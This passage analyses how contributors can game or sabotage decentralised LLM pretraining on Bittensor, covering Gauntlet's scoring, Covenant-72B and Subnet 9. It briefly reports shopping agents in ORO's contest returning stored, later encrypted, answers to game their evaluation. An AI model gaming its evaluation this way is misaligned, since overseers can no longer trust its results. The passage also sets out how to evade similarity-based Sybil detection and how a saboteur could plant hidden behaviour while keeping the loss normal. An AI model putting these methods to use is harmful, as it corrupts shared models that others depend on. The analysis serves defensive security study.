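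### Gaining weight in the average

Nothing comparable discourages a participant from splitting into several identities when the run combines the updates. In Covenant-72B, every selected update had equal weight, regardless of the compute behind it. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 24.4 active contributors per round, of whom Gauntlet selected 16.9. In a round with 17 selected updates, a person who submitted one of them supplies 5.9 percent of the averaged update, a person who submitted five supplies 29.4 percent, and a person who submitted nine supplies 52.9 percent.

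With $a = 1$ and $c = 2$, someone who splits a pool of machines nine ways receives one ninth of the pay but, if all nine updates are selected, nine times the weight. A person who wants money would avoid this trade, but a saboteur might accept it. At eight B200s each, nine identities need only 72 processors, a small number for a company or a government. In a round with all 20 places full, nine identities would supply 45 percent of the updates, and a majority would take eleven.

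An attacker can influence an average without a majority, since even a 5.9 percent share moves the model a little in every round. A majority also gives the attacker control of the median size that the run used to rescale every update.

Weighting updates by the compute behind them would remove the gain from posing as several participants, but a validator would need a reliable way to measure that compute. It is also impossible to tell from the published figures how many people took part. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identity numbers over the whole run and called this a lower bound on the number of participants, because a number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several numbers, so the true number of participants could be lower than 70.

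### Looking for similar updates

Another approach is to look for false identities in the updates. FoolsGold, which Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, does this for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own private data. The server adds up each participant's updates over time and compares the directions of the totals using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). It then gives less weight to participants whose totals are too similar. This assumes that one attacker's identities all push the model the same way, while honest participants send different updates because their data differ.

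Comparing updates is an unreliable way to detect Sybils in open pretraining. Lidin and colleagues assume that all contributors train on random samples of the same data. Honest updates should then have much in common, so a strict similarity test would penalize honest contributors. An attacker who gives each identity its own text and trains on it properly produces updates that no comparison can distinguish from those of separate contributors.

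An attacker who trains only once can also disguise the copies. Adding fresh random noise each round would not work for long, because the noise tends to cancel out over time while the shared part accumulates. But suppose that the real update is $u$ and the attacker picks an unrelated distortion $d$ of the same size. One identity sends $u + d$ in every round, and another sends $u - d$. Their similarity is

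$$\frac{(u+d)\cdot(u-d)}{\|u+d\|\,\|u-d\|} = \frac{\|u\|^2 - \|d\|^2}{\|u\|^2 + \|d\|^2} = 0$$

An attacker with two identities can submit an update $u$ from both, adding a distortion to one copy and subtracting it from the other. The two submissions appear unrelated, but the distortions cancel in the average and leave $u$ with the weight of two contributors. Compression would make the cancellation less exact. The distortion would probably lower each identity's score on a usefulness test like Gauntlet's, which gives some protection that a similarity test like FoolsGold lacks. FoolsGold also has nothing to compare when an attacker uses only one identity.

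### Concentration of stake and rewards

Weighting validators by stake avoids these problems, but it gives power to whoever holds the most tokens. In the first Gauntlet run, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of contributors whose updates counted.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how concentrated stake was, using daily records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake and received about 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

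The 90 percent figure makes control look somewhat more concentrated than it was, because it includes miners, who need little or no stake. Among validators alone, the median was 66 percent. A large wallet may also hold tokens that many people have delegated to one validator, although that validator still sets the scores. But one person can own several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data end just before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets.

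They also found that miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with the trust scores validators gave them (0.1 to 0.3), and concluded that stake drives rewards. But Bittensor pays miners in stake, so the correlation may partly arise because miners who earn more accumulate more stake.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet, or counting large holdings at a declining rate, to spread control more widely. Both proposals would reward Sybil attacks. If a wallet's weight were the square root of its stake, 10,000 tokens would count as 100 in one wallet and as 1,000 when divided equally among 100 wallets. Splitting gains nothing when weight is proportional to stake, but raising stake to any power below 1 would give large holders a reason to open more wallets.

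## Scoring contributors by how much they reduce the loss

Registration fees and deposits make identities cost something, but they don't show whether the person behind an identity trained anything. To pay contributors for training, a network has to score their results. An earlier Bittensor contest, on Subnet 9, scored finished models. Gauntlet scores the update each contributor sends in each round.

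### Subnet 9: paying for the best model

From November 2023, miners on Subnet 9 each trained a complete language model and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. The company Macrocosmos ran this contest, and its *LLM pretraining* (2024) describes the rules. Validators measured every model's perplexity on random batches of text from a large public dataset, then compared the models in pairs. The model with the lower perplexity won the batch, but a newer model had to beat an older one by 0.5 percent, so it needed a perplexity below 7.96 to beat an older model's 8.00. Without this margin, a miner could have downloaded the best model, changed it slightly and collected the reward.

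A formula then turned each model's win rate $R_i$, the fraction of its comparisons that it won, into a share of the pay:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.01$$

Because T is so small, a model that won 60 percent of its comparisons earned about 150 times as much as one that won 55 percent. Macrocosmos put the best model's share of the rewards at 96 percent. This concentration was meant to attract a few committed teams, and it made Sybil attacks pointless because only one model could win.

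It also gave the leader a reason to hold back its best work. A miner already earning nearly everything gained nothing by publishing a better model, and doing so gave rivals a better starting point for their own training. Macrocosmos wrote that a miner's ideal strategy was to keep one model at the top of the table and several stronger ones in reserve, ready for a challenger. It called this a design flaw and planned to shrink the 0.5 percent margin over time, so that a leader who published no improvements would become easier to overtake. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), also from Macrocosmos, still listed hoarding as a core problem of the contest.

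Miners could also publish a model that rivals could not build on. One trick was to enlarge certain last-layer weights that rarely affect the output. The model's predictions hardly got worse, but anyone who resumed training got enormous gradients that ruined the model.

The contest had two other drawbacks. The miners' computers never worked on the same model at the same time, so no model could be larger than one miner could train alone. Because losers earned almost nothing, few people entered. Crucible Labs' slide deck *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (December 2024) reports six miners.

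The models improved mainly at what the contest measured. The best 7-billion-parameter entry had a perplexity of 8.59 on FineWeb-Edu, the dataset validators were using, and beat Falcon-7B, an openly released model with 9.94. But it did worse than Falcon-7B on the other two datasets Macrocosmos tested (7.08 against 6.56, and 13.65 against 11.06). Macrocosmos nevertheless concluded that its models matched Falcon-7B on every test. Macrocosmos later began scoring models on several datasets at once, according to its *Subnet 9*, though it still paid only the top model in each competition.

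### The loss score

Gauntlet came from Templar AI, the group now called Covenant AI. It also measures loss on randomly drawn text, but it applies the measurement to one contributor's update, so that many contributors can earn money by improving the same model. In their 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues define the score of contributor $p$ in round $t$ on a batch of text $D$ as

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta\,\Delta_p, D)$$

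Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta_t$ is the shared model, $\Delta_p$ is the contributor's update, and $\beta$ is a small step size, unrelated to the $\beta$ in SparseLoCo. The validator measures the model's loss on the batch, applies the update to a copy of the model, and measures the loss again. If the loss falls from 2.700 to 2.697, the score is 0.003. If the loss rises, the score is negative.

This takes little compute because the validator only has to run the model forward over a small amount of text. It does not need the contributor's data or any record of how the contributor trained.

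The validator applies a contributor's update with a smaller step than the run itself uses, because a single update is noisier than the average of fifteen. Lidin and colleagues found that large steps often gave negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

### Turning noisy scores into ratings

Even with small steps, the same contributor using the same method can get very different scores in consecutive rounds, because both the model and the test text change. The validator also doesn't have time to score everyone. In the 2025 run it scored five contributors per round, so with 50 active contributors, each would have been scored about once every ten rounds. Averaging the raw scores would partly reward people for being tested in easy rounds.

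Lidin and colleagues noticed that the order of the scores within a round was much more reliable than their size. Contributors who had trained on more text tended to score better than others in the same round. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match between the five contributors, ranks them by their loss scores on random text, and passes the ranking to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As with chess ratings, beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. OpenSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Two contributors who have never been in the same round can still be compared through opponents they have in common. The resulting rating is the contributor's LossRating.

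### Testing for copied and duplicated updates

A high score shows only that a contributor's updates are useful. A copy of another contributor's update would score as well as the original, and one update submitted under two names would earn the same score twice.

To detect this, Gauntlet gives every contributor different text in each round, which it must include in its training. The validator measures the loss score on a sample of that assigned text, $D_p$, and on random text, $D_{\text{rand}}$. Training on a passage usually improves predictions of that passage more than predictions of other text, so an honest contributor should do better on $D_p$. The validator keeps a running score:

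$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{rand}})\big)$$

The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps more on the random text. The factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight old results keep.

Suppose an honest contributor's update does better on its assigned text than on the other sample 80 percent of the time. The sign then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the running score tends to 0.6. A copier submits an update that someone else made from other text. Neither sample was used to make that update, so the sign is +1 about half the time and the copier's running score tends to 0. The score for the second copy of a duplicated update tends to 0 for the same reason.

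The scores of honest contributors and copiers take time to separate. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, an honest newcomer starting from 0 would reach about 0.39 after ten evaluations and 0.53 after twenty. A copier's score would typically vary by about 0.23 either side of 0, so a copier would sometimes look like a mediocre honest contributor for a while. A higher $\gamma$ would reduce this variation but make the system slower to detect that someone had stopped working.

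In the later Covenant-72B run, contributors received a negative score if their update reduced the loss on random text more than on their assigned text (Lidin et al., 2026). Different contributors' assigned text could overlap, which weakens the test slightly because a copier whose text overlaps with its victim's has a better than even chance of passing.

### Late, missing and out-of-date contributors

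Each round, the validator also runs some fast checks on a larger group. A contributor fails if it uploads nothing, uploads outside a short window at the end of the round, or sends a file in the wrong format. It also fails if its copy of the model has drifted too far from the validator's. To test this, each contributor publishes two parameter values from every tensor (block of parameters) in its model, and the validator computes

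$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{peer}}\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of published values and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the 2025 run, aggregation kept only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so every round moved each parameter by exactly $\alpha$, up or down. Dividing the average difference by $\alpha$ therefore gives a rough count of how many rounds apart the two copies are. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001 and the values differ by 0.0005 on average, the score is 5, above the limit of 3. The count can be too low, because a parameter that moves up in one round and down in the next ends where it started. And anyone can keep a copy up to date by downloading the combined updates, so passing this check is no evidence of training.

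Each failure multiplies the running score $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five failures cut an honest contributor's score from 0.6 to about 0.14. The validator always includes the current top contributors in these checks. A round in the 2025 run took 84 seconds, according to Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated profile of the project, so a top contributor whose machine crashed would fail five checks in seven minutes.

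### From scores to pay

The final score is the running score multiplied by the rating:

$$\text{PeerScore}_p = \mu_p \times \text{LossRating}_p$$

Multiplying means that a copier can't make up for a running score near 0 with a high rating. The validator then converts the scores into shares of the reward:

$$x_p = \frac{(\text{PeerScore}_p - \min_k \text{PeerScore}_k)^2}{\sum_j (\text{PeerScore}_j - \min_k \text{PeerScore}_k)^2}$$

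Squaring is meant to favour one strong identity over several weak ones, but it does so only under the condition on compute given in the previous section. The example below uses invented ratings, and its last column shows what happens when a fifth contributor joins with a score of −5.

| Contributor | Running score | Rating | Final score | Share of pay | Share with a fifth contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
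| Honest | 0.60 | 30 | 18.0 | 41% | 40% |
| Honest, more useful updates | 0.60 | 35 | 21.0 | 58% | 51% |
| Honest, failed five fast checks | 0.14 | 30 | 4.3 | 1% | 6% |
| Copier | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 | 0% | 3% |

The copier earns nothing when it has the lowest score, but 3 percent when someone else scores lower, because the formula measures each score relative to the lowest one. An idle participant can therefore earn some money in a group that includes a few very bad participants.

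The shares also determine whose updates enter the model. The 15 contributors with the highest shares each get a weight of 1/15 in the average, and everyone else gets a weight of zero. Lower-ranked contributors still receive some pay and replace any of the top 15 who drop out. Selection relies on past performance, so most of the updates that enter the model in a given round have not themselves been scored.

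### What Templar-1B showed

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, over 20,000 rounds on FineWeb-Edu. The starter software trained on about 400,000 tokens per round, but contributors could modify it, and one H100 processor could handle more in that time. For comparison, the team trained a model of the same size conventionally with AdamW on 120 billion tokens, equivalent to 15 contributors each processing 400,000 tokens per round. The table also includes published results for training without Gauntlet but with DeMo, the compression method Templar-1B used.

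| Model | Training text | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | FineWeb-Edu | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| DeMo 1B | Dolmo | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |
| AdamW 1B | FineWeb-Edu | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, and the scores are percentages. Templar-1B did about as well as the AdamW model. But the comparison is per round, and nobody knows how many tokens the contributors processed. If they processed nearly 200 billion, Templar-1B needed two-thirds more text than the AdamW model to reach similar scores. The gap between Templar-1B and DeMo 1B may come from their different training text.

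Templar-1B's loss fell faster than the AdamW model's in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors trained on extra text or tuned their settings to earn more. That is plausible, but they could not observe what contributors did, and they had no comparison run in which the same people trained without scoring. The run shows that open participation with Gauntlet can produce a normal model of this size, but it gives little information about how many contributors tried to cheat or how many succeeded.

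The team also simulated three contributors: one using the standard 400,000 tokens per round, one using 800,000, and one that paused for three rounds and then resumed with an out-of-date model. The raw loss scores fluctuated from round to round, but the ratings soon ranked the contributor using 800,000 tokens highest and the one with the out-of-date model lowest. None of the three was a copier or a saboteur, so the simulation tested the rating but not the assigned-data test.

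### Hard cases

#### Helping only on the scored text

An update might reduce the loss on the text the validator checks but on little else. The rating gives some protection because it uses random text that contributors should not know in advance. But contributors know their assigned text, and the assigned-data test rewards those who fit it closely. By training on it several times, a contributor might do better on it 95 percent of the time instead of 80 percent, which would raise its running score from 0.6 to 0.9. Its rating could then fall from 30 to 20 without its final score dropping below the 18 it would earn honestly. According to Bittensor's profile, contributors who overfit in this way receive lower scores, but under the formula that happens only if the drop in their rating outweighs the gain in their running score.

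#### Training on more text

Gauntlet is supposed to reward extra training, but its assigned-data test may penalize it. If a contributor adds as much other text as its assignment contains, the assigned text makes up only half of its training data and affects the update less. Suppose the advantage on assigned text also halves, and the noise follows a bell curve. Then a contributor that did better on its assigned text 80 percent of the time would do so only about 66 percent of the time, and its running score would fall from 0.6 to about 0.33. Even if the extra text raised its rating from 30 to 35, its final score would fall from 18 to about 11.

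The simulation results include only loss scores and ratings, so they do not settle this. A contributor could avoid the loss by giving its assigned text more weight, and the fast progress in the first half of Templar-1B suggests that some people found it worthwhile to work harder.

#### Sharing one computation

Ten identities could pool their assigned texts, train on all of them, and each submit the same high-quality update. By the same reasoning, each identity's text would then have only a tenth of its usual influence. Each identity would do better on its assigned text about 53 percent of the time, for a running score of about 0.07, so the test discourages straightforward pooling.

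In Templar-1B, each contributor sent essentially one large gradient per round, so a careful group could do better by computing a gradient for each text once and mixing them differently for each identity, with extra weight on that identity's own text. This requires almost no additional computation. A copier could similarly add a little real training on its own text to a stolen update. The test records only whether the assigned text did better, not by how much, so a small amount of real work can make a mostly copied update pass. A copier does need to obtain the other file before the deadline, and honest contributors can make this harder by uploading at the last moment, at the risk of being late.

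#### A dishonest validator

In the 2025 run, the validator with the most stake drew up the list of selected contributors and supplied the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. It could have put its own identities on the list, or told a friend which random text it would use. Pay was better protected, because Bittensor combines the scores of several validators.

Other validators can check a suspicious score, since every update is stored publicly with a timestamp. But even honest validators' scores disagree, because they draw different random text and test different contributors, so mild favouritism would be hard to tell from noise.

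Validators can also skip evaluation. According to a guide from Bittensor, some copy the scores that other validators publish and still earn rewards. When many do this, the combined score depends on the evaluations of a few.

### Recorded cases of gaming

The clearest attack on Templar took place on Christmas Day, probably in 2024. Bittensor's profile reports that someone disrupted the whole network by sending updates with very large values, and that the developers spent 48 hours on repairs. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often receive poor loss scores. But in their published algorithm, the validator uses only the sign of each entry to score an update, so multiplying an update by a thousand would not change its score. The aggregation step therefore has to protect against this attack, and Templar-1B scaled every update to the same size before averaging.

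The same profile describes contributors who earned good ratings and then switched off their machines to keep earning from those ratings. Any rating that gives lasting weight to past performance is vulnerable to this. The 0.75 penalty deals with those who stop uploading, but someone who keeps sending low-compute filler on time will pass the fast checks and lose money only as new evaluations come in.

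Other contributors worked faster. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on Covenant-72B, explains that when contributors got faster, the organisers usually noticed and shortened the time allowed per round. This sped up the whole run and made the estimates of training text more reliable, but it also meant that an inventive contributor kept its advantage only for a time. The report also mentions, without calling it cheating, that some contributors fell out of step or uploaded at the wrong time, which led the organisers to revise the rewards.

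Evidence from related contests is stronger. Between training runs, Covenant AI ran Crusades, a competition to write faster training code. Miners "broke" its first version within a day, according to *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* on TAO Daily, a cryptocurrency news site. The organisers relaunched it with a winner-takes-all prize. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* explains that the winner received about 5 percent of the miners' tokens and the organisers destroyed the rest, or all of them if they detected cheating.

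ORO's *How we stop miners from abusing our incentive mechanism* describes a Bittensor contest to build software agents that shop online. Within weeks, the leading agents were returning stored answers instead of shopping, and those answers scored over 90 percent. When ORO began checking submitted code for plain-text answers, some miners encrypted them. Gauntlet is less exposed to this trick because its random test text changes every round, whereas ORO's miners could prepare answers in advance.

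All of these accounts come from organisers or from sites close to Bittensor, and none includes an independent audit of who received the money. But they establish that miners look for weaknesses quickly and persistently. Few attacks on Gauntlet have been published, which is only weak evidence that it is hard to game, because a successful copier would have no reason to reveal the copying.

### Paying for usefulness or for prescribed work

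Macrocosmos replaced the Subnet 9 contest with IOTA, a system described by Quinque and colleagues in which many miners train parts of one large model. A validator secretly picks a miner at random, re-runs part of its training, and compares the results. The miner then earns a fixed amount for every batch it has processed correctly, and this credit expires after a set time. Miners therefore have no reason to hoard, and those who do equal work earn equal amounts.

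Miners on IOTA also cannot improve the method. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that a validator can check work only by reproducing it, so a miner who invents a better training step would fail the check. Lidin and colleagues make the same criticism of proof-of-learning, in which a contributor keeps a log that lets a checker re-run selected steps. Under Gauntlet, a contributor who finds a better learning rate or a more efficient way to use their processors can profit immediately.

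An organiser who pays contributors for usefulness gives up knowing how the model was made. Covenant AI could only estimate how many tokens its contributors processed, and it could not confirm whether they trained on anything besides the assigned text. Contributors could have used copyrighted books or the answers to benchmark questions, and an update with hidden harmful effects can still lower the loss on ordinary text. A validator that re-runs the work would detect such departures from the assigned training, at least in the steps it repeats.

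Paying miners for prescribed work has the opposite weakness. A miner who follows a bad recipe perfectly earns full pay while the model gets worse, so the organiser bears the whole risk of choosing a bad recipe. Checking also takes more computation, because a validator has to repeat part of the training, whereas Gauntlet needs only a few passes over a small sample of text.

Gauntlet already combines the two approaches to some extent. It pays for results, but its assigned-data test also checks prescribed work and takes little compute. Giving the test more weight makes copying harder and reduces what a contributor gains from training on data the organisers did not assign.

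## Covenant-72B: what the largest open pretraining run showed

After Templar-1B, Covenant AI used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times larger. The run opened on 12 September 2025, according to Covenant AI. Lidin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 and described it as the largest collaborative pretraining run over the internet so far. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained for 6,190 rounds, which would take roughly three months at the stated pace of about 21 minutes per round.

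Almost all the training text came from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages. For the last 90 rounds, the organisers switched to 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics, in a phase they call annealing. A quarter of this was ordinary web text, included to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

Lidin and colleagues estimate the total at about 1.1 trillion tokens. They report 1.09 trillion by round 6,100, while the published settings and the average number of selected contributors would give about 1.2 trillion. Covenant AI says it corrects its estimates for failed uploads, which may explain the gap.

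### Changes to Gauntlet

Covenant-72B introduced negative scores for updates that helped more on random text than on their assigned text. Lidin and colleagues do not give the formula, so it is unclear how quickly a cheater would be excluded. In the previous section's example, an honest contributor fails this test in one round out of five and a copier in one out of two. Excluding contributors after a single failure would often remove honest ones, but if the validator averaged many results, a copier's score would still end up near zero.

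Covenant-72B also limited the size of updates differently. Templar-1B's aggregation kept only the sign of each entry, so Lidin and colleagues could give every update the same length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In SparseLoCo, the size of the average update determines how far the model moves, so Covenant-72B scaled updates to their median length, which presumably kept the steps realistic. If sixteen updates have a length of about 1 and one has a length of 1,000, the median is still about 1, and the large update is scaled down to match the others. This would stop an attack like the one on Christmas Day, but it does not limit the direction in which an update moves the model.

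### Who took part

In an average round, Gauntlet selected 16.9 of the 24.4 active contributors, leaving out about 31 percent of submissions. The organisers wanted slightly more contributors than the 20 places in each round so that a replacement was always ready. Lidin and colleagues also mention failed checks, poor updates and suspected copying, but they do not say how many submissions fell into each group, so the 31 percent is not a measure of cheating.

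The run kept going as people joined and left. Towards the middle, participation was too low to reach the token target on schedule, so the organisers held the learning rate constant for 13,500 local steps (450 rounds), which added about a week.

The number of people who took part can't be determined from the run's 70 or more identity numbers, because one owner can hold several numbers and a number can be transferred to someone else. A contributor who lost its slot and registered again could receive a new number and be counted twice. An average of 16.9 selected contributors with eight B200s each comes to about 135 processors, which one cloud company could supply. The published figures are consistent with a few firms doing most of the work. Payment records on the blockchain might link some identities, but an owner could avoid this by using separate wallets.

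### Was the communication really that fast?

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the machines spent about 94.5 percent of their time training. They report this for a connection that never exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. INTELLECT-1, whose model was about a seventh of the size, needed 8.3 minutes of communication after every 38 minutes of training.

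The 70 seconds do not fit the stated speeds. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, or 16 gigabits, and a contributor has to upload its own and download up to 19 others. The table shows how long this takes at the stated speeds and at speeds eight times higher, which is what the same numbers would mean in megabytes instead of megabits. The last column assumes the software packed the positions as tightly as theoretically possible, which would shrink each update to 1.33 gigabytes.

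| Unit for 110 up and 500 down | Upload | Download | Total | Total with tightest packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megabits per second, as reported | 2.4 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| Megabytes per second | 18 seconds | 76 seconds | 94 seconds | 63 seconds |

The most likely explanation is a mistake in the units, because the upload alone would take twice the reported total if the speeds were in megabits, while the times are close to 70 seconds if they are in megabytes. Sarfi and colleagues also give the speeds in megabits in the July 2026 version of their paper, but the two papers share several authors and could share the mistake. Sarfi and colleagues say the 70 seconds came from tests of a 70-billion-parameter model on one test machine. The duration is plausible, since Covenant AI separately reported a communication overhead of 6 percent during the live run.

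An earlier test has the same problem. Sarfi and colleagues report 12 seconds of communication for a model with 8 billion parameters. With Covenant-72B's compression and 15 contributors, communication would take about 65 seconds if link speeds are in megabits per second and 8 seconds if they are in megabytes per second. The tests could also have used smaller updates than the final run, but the 72-billion-parameter model's updates would have had to be more than eight times smaller to account for its reported time.

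If the speeds were in megabytes, a contributor needed a download connection of about 4 gigabits per second to keep up, which is common in data centres but far beyond most homes. Someone with a 500-megabit connection would have taken more than 12 minutes to exchange updates, while everyone else took about one, and would have missed the deadline or started the next round late. If the whole group had used such connections, the machines would have spent about 62 percent of their time training, compared with 82 percent for INTELLECT-1.

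The mistake probably excluded few people, because anyone with eight B200s was likely to keep them in a data centre already. But it weakens the claim that the run worked over "commodity internet". The run shows that machines in separate data centres can train together over the internet, not that people with household connections could take part. Cheaper hardware requirements would not be enough to admit them, and a larger group would make the bandwidth problem worse, because each contributor downloads every selected update.

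The 94.5 percent also measures the share of time the machines spent computing, not how efficiently they computed. Sarfi and colleagues assume in a simulation that a B200 runs at 40 percent of its theoretical 4.5 quadrillion operations per second. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), eight B200s at that speed would finish one round's training in about six minutes instead of 20. If contributors had reached that speed, 70 seconds of communication would have taken about 16 percent of each round.

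### Comparing the benchmarks

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B alongside other openly released models. The table includes two earlier models that approved contributors trained over the internet and two trained in data centres: K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All scores are percentages.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience checkpoint | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
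|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
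| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat the other two internet-trained models on every test, but the comparison is uneven. Covenant-72B is seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 and used about eight times as much training computation. The Consilience checkpoint came early in its planned training and scored 24.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each, where random guessing gives 25%.

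K2 and Llama 2 70B are better comparisons. Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of seven tests and Llama 2 70B on two, with fewer training tokens than either. This is good evidence that the run produced a model of normal quality for its size, without serious damage from faulty or dishonest contributors. The comparison cannot show how much training over the internet with strangers reduced quality, because the models also differ in data, tokenizers and training recipes.

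Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from annealing, which used about 1.3 percent of the total training text. The model scored 62.5 before annealing, below both K2 and Llama 2 70B, and 67.1 afterwards. Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Sarfi and colleagues give K2 an MMLU score of 63.9, apparently for the same model that scores 65.5 in the table, and the difference is as large as Covenant-72B's lead.

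Lidin and colleagues suggest that Covenant-72B did worse on some tests because of differences in data and recipes rather than the training method. They may be right, but the same differences could explain why it did better on others. DCLM is newer than the data behind Llama 2, and its creators chose their filters by training test models and comparing them. Better text could therefore have hidden a loss in performance caused by the training method.

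A proper control would train the same model on the same text in one data centre. Sarfi and colleagues say this was not practical because of the cost and logistics. Their small experiments with honest simulated workers are the closest substitute, and they suggest that the method raises the loss somewhat. In the Covenant-72B run, workers sent 1.56 percent of the entries in each update, after 30 local steps. When 16 simulated workers sent that share while training a model with 512 million parameters, the loss was 2.76 with 15 local steps and 2.92 with 50, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. The gap was only 0.02 for a model with 2 billion parameters and 50 local steps, but its workers sent four times as large a share. Nobody has measured the gap at 72 billion parameters.

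Covenant AI also fine-tuned the model for conversation on 14.8 billion tokens. The chat model followed instructions much better than K2's (64.7 against 45.5 on IFEval) but did worse on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0 on GSM8K). The developers fine-tuned it separately from the open run, so these scores are weak evidence about permissionless training.

### Against the models of 2026

Covenant-72B is a weak model by 2026 standards. In *ImportAI 449*, a March 2026 issue of his AI newsletter, Jack Clark compared it with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. He wrote that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". He estimated that it used about 160 processors, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for frontier models. The model also trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words, which fine-tuning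 extended to 8,192 tokens.

A later model from the same Bittensor subnet seems to have overtaken Covenant-72B with far fewer parameters. Covenant AI announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor (BlockEden.xyz, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, 2026), and another team then ran a contest on Subnet 3. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the resulting model, which has 8.6 billion parameters. For 70 days, miners tried to improve on the current best model, much as on Subnet 9. A challenger won only if statistical tests on identical text showed that its loss was lower by a set margin. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded.

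The final model scored 75.3 on MMLU and beat Covenant-72B on ten of the eleven benchmarks that Dendrite Holdings lists. The developers reported these results themselves, and nobody has independently reproduced them. The developers also do not name the twelve datasets in the contest or say whether they checked them for benchmark questions, so the scores may be too high. On GPQA, the hardest science test, Covenant-72B scored 30.0 and the newer model scored 34.0; random guessing would score about 25.

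### Which threats the run tested

Covenant-72B tested things that simulations cannot, because its contributors were strangers who could join and leave at will and who earned more if they found a cheaper way to satisfy the validator. Covenant AI reported few loss spikes early in the run, and the final model works normally, which suggests that ordinary cheating and malfunctioning machines did not seriously harm training.

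The run gives much less information about how much contributors cheated. Lidin and colleagues did not publish the contributors' scores, which might have shown whether honest contributors stood clearly apart from the rest. They also did not report using a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Such a team could have registered under false names, submitted copied or duplicated updates, and recorded how many Gauntlet selected and how much they earned. Without known cheats to test against, a low number of detected copies could mean that few people copied or that Gauntlet missed most of the copies.

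The run also did not show what would happen in a planned attack. A saboteur had little reason to target a research model with few users, but would have more reason if many people depended on it. Someone who wanted to plant hidden behaviour would try to keep the loss and benchmark scores normal, so good results on both are weak evidence that nobody tried.

Covenant AI reports that the large model caused validator faults, such as running out of memory. Contributors relied on the lead validator's saved copies of the model, so its failures could put them out of sync too. The organisers fixed these faults as they appeared. A dishonest validator would be harder to deal with because it could cheat while appearing to work normally, and the run did not test whether anyone would notice.

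## Checking work when the model is split among contributors

Gauntlet's loss score works because each contributor sends an update to the whole model, which a validator can test separately from the others. When a run splits the model into pipeline stages, no contributor has such an update to send.

In Pluralis-8B, a contributor's machine held four of the model's 32 layers and returned only activations and gradients, which have no loss of their own. Only the last stage can compute a loss, and by then the passage has gone through one machine in each of the seven stages. If the loss is high, any of the seven machines could be at fault, or the passage may be hard to predict.

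Errors also spread along the route. If a machine in the third stage returns false activations, honest machines in later stages work from bad inputs and produce strange results. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, point out that the usual defence, a robust average that limits the influence of outliers, does not work here. Software can average two contributors' whole-model updates because they describe changes to the same parameters, but activations from two machines belong to different passages or layers and cannot be meaningfully averaged.

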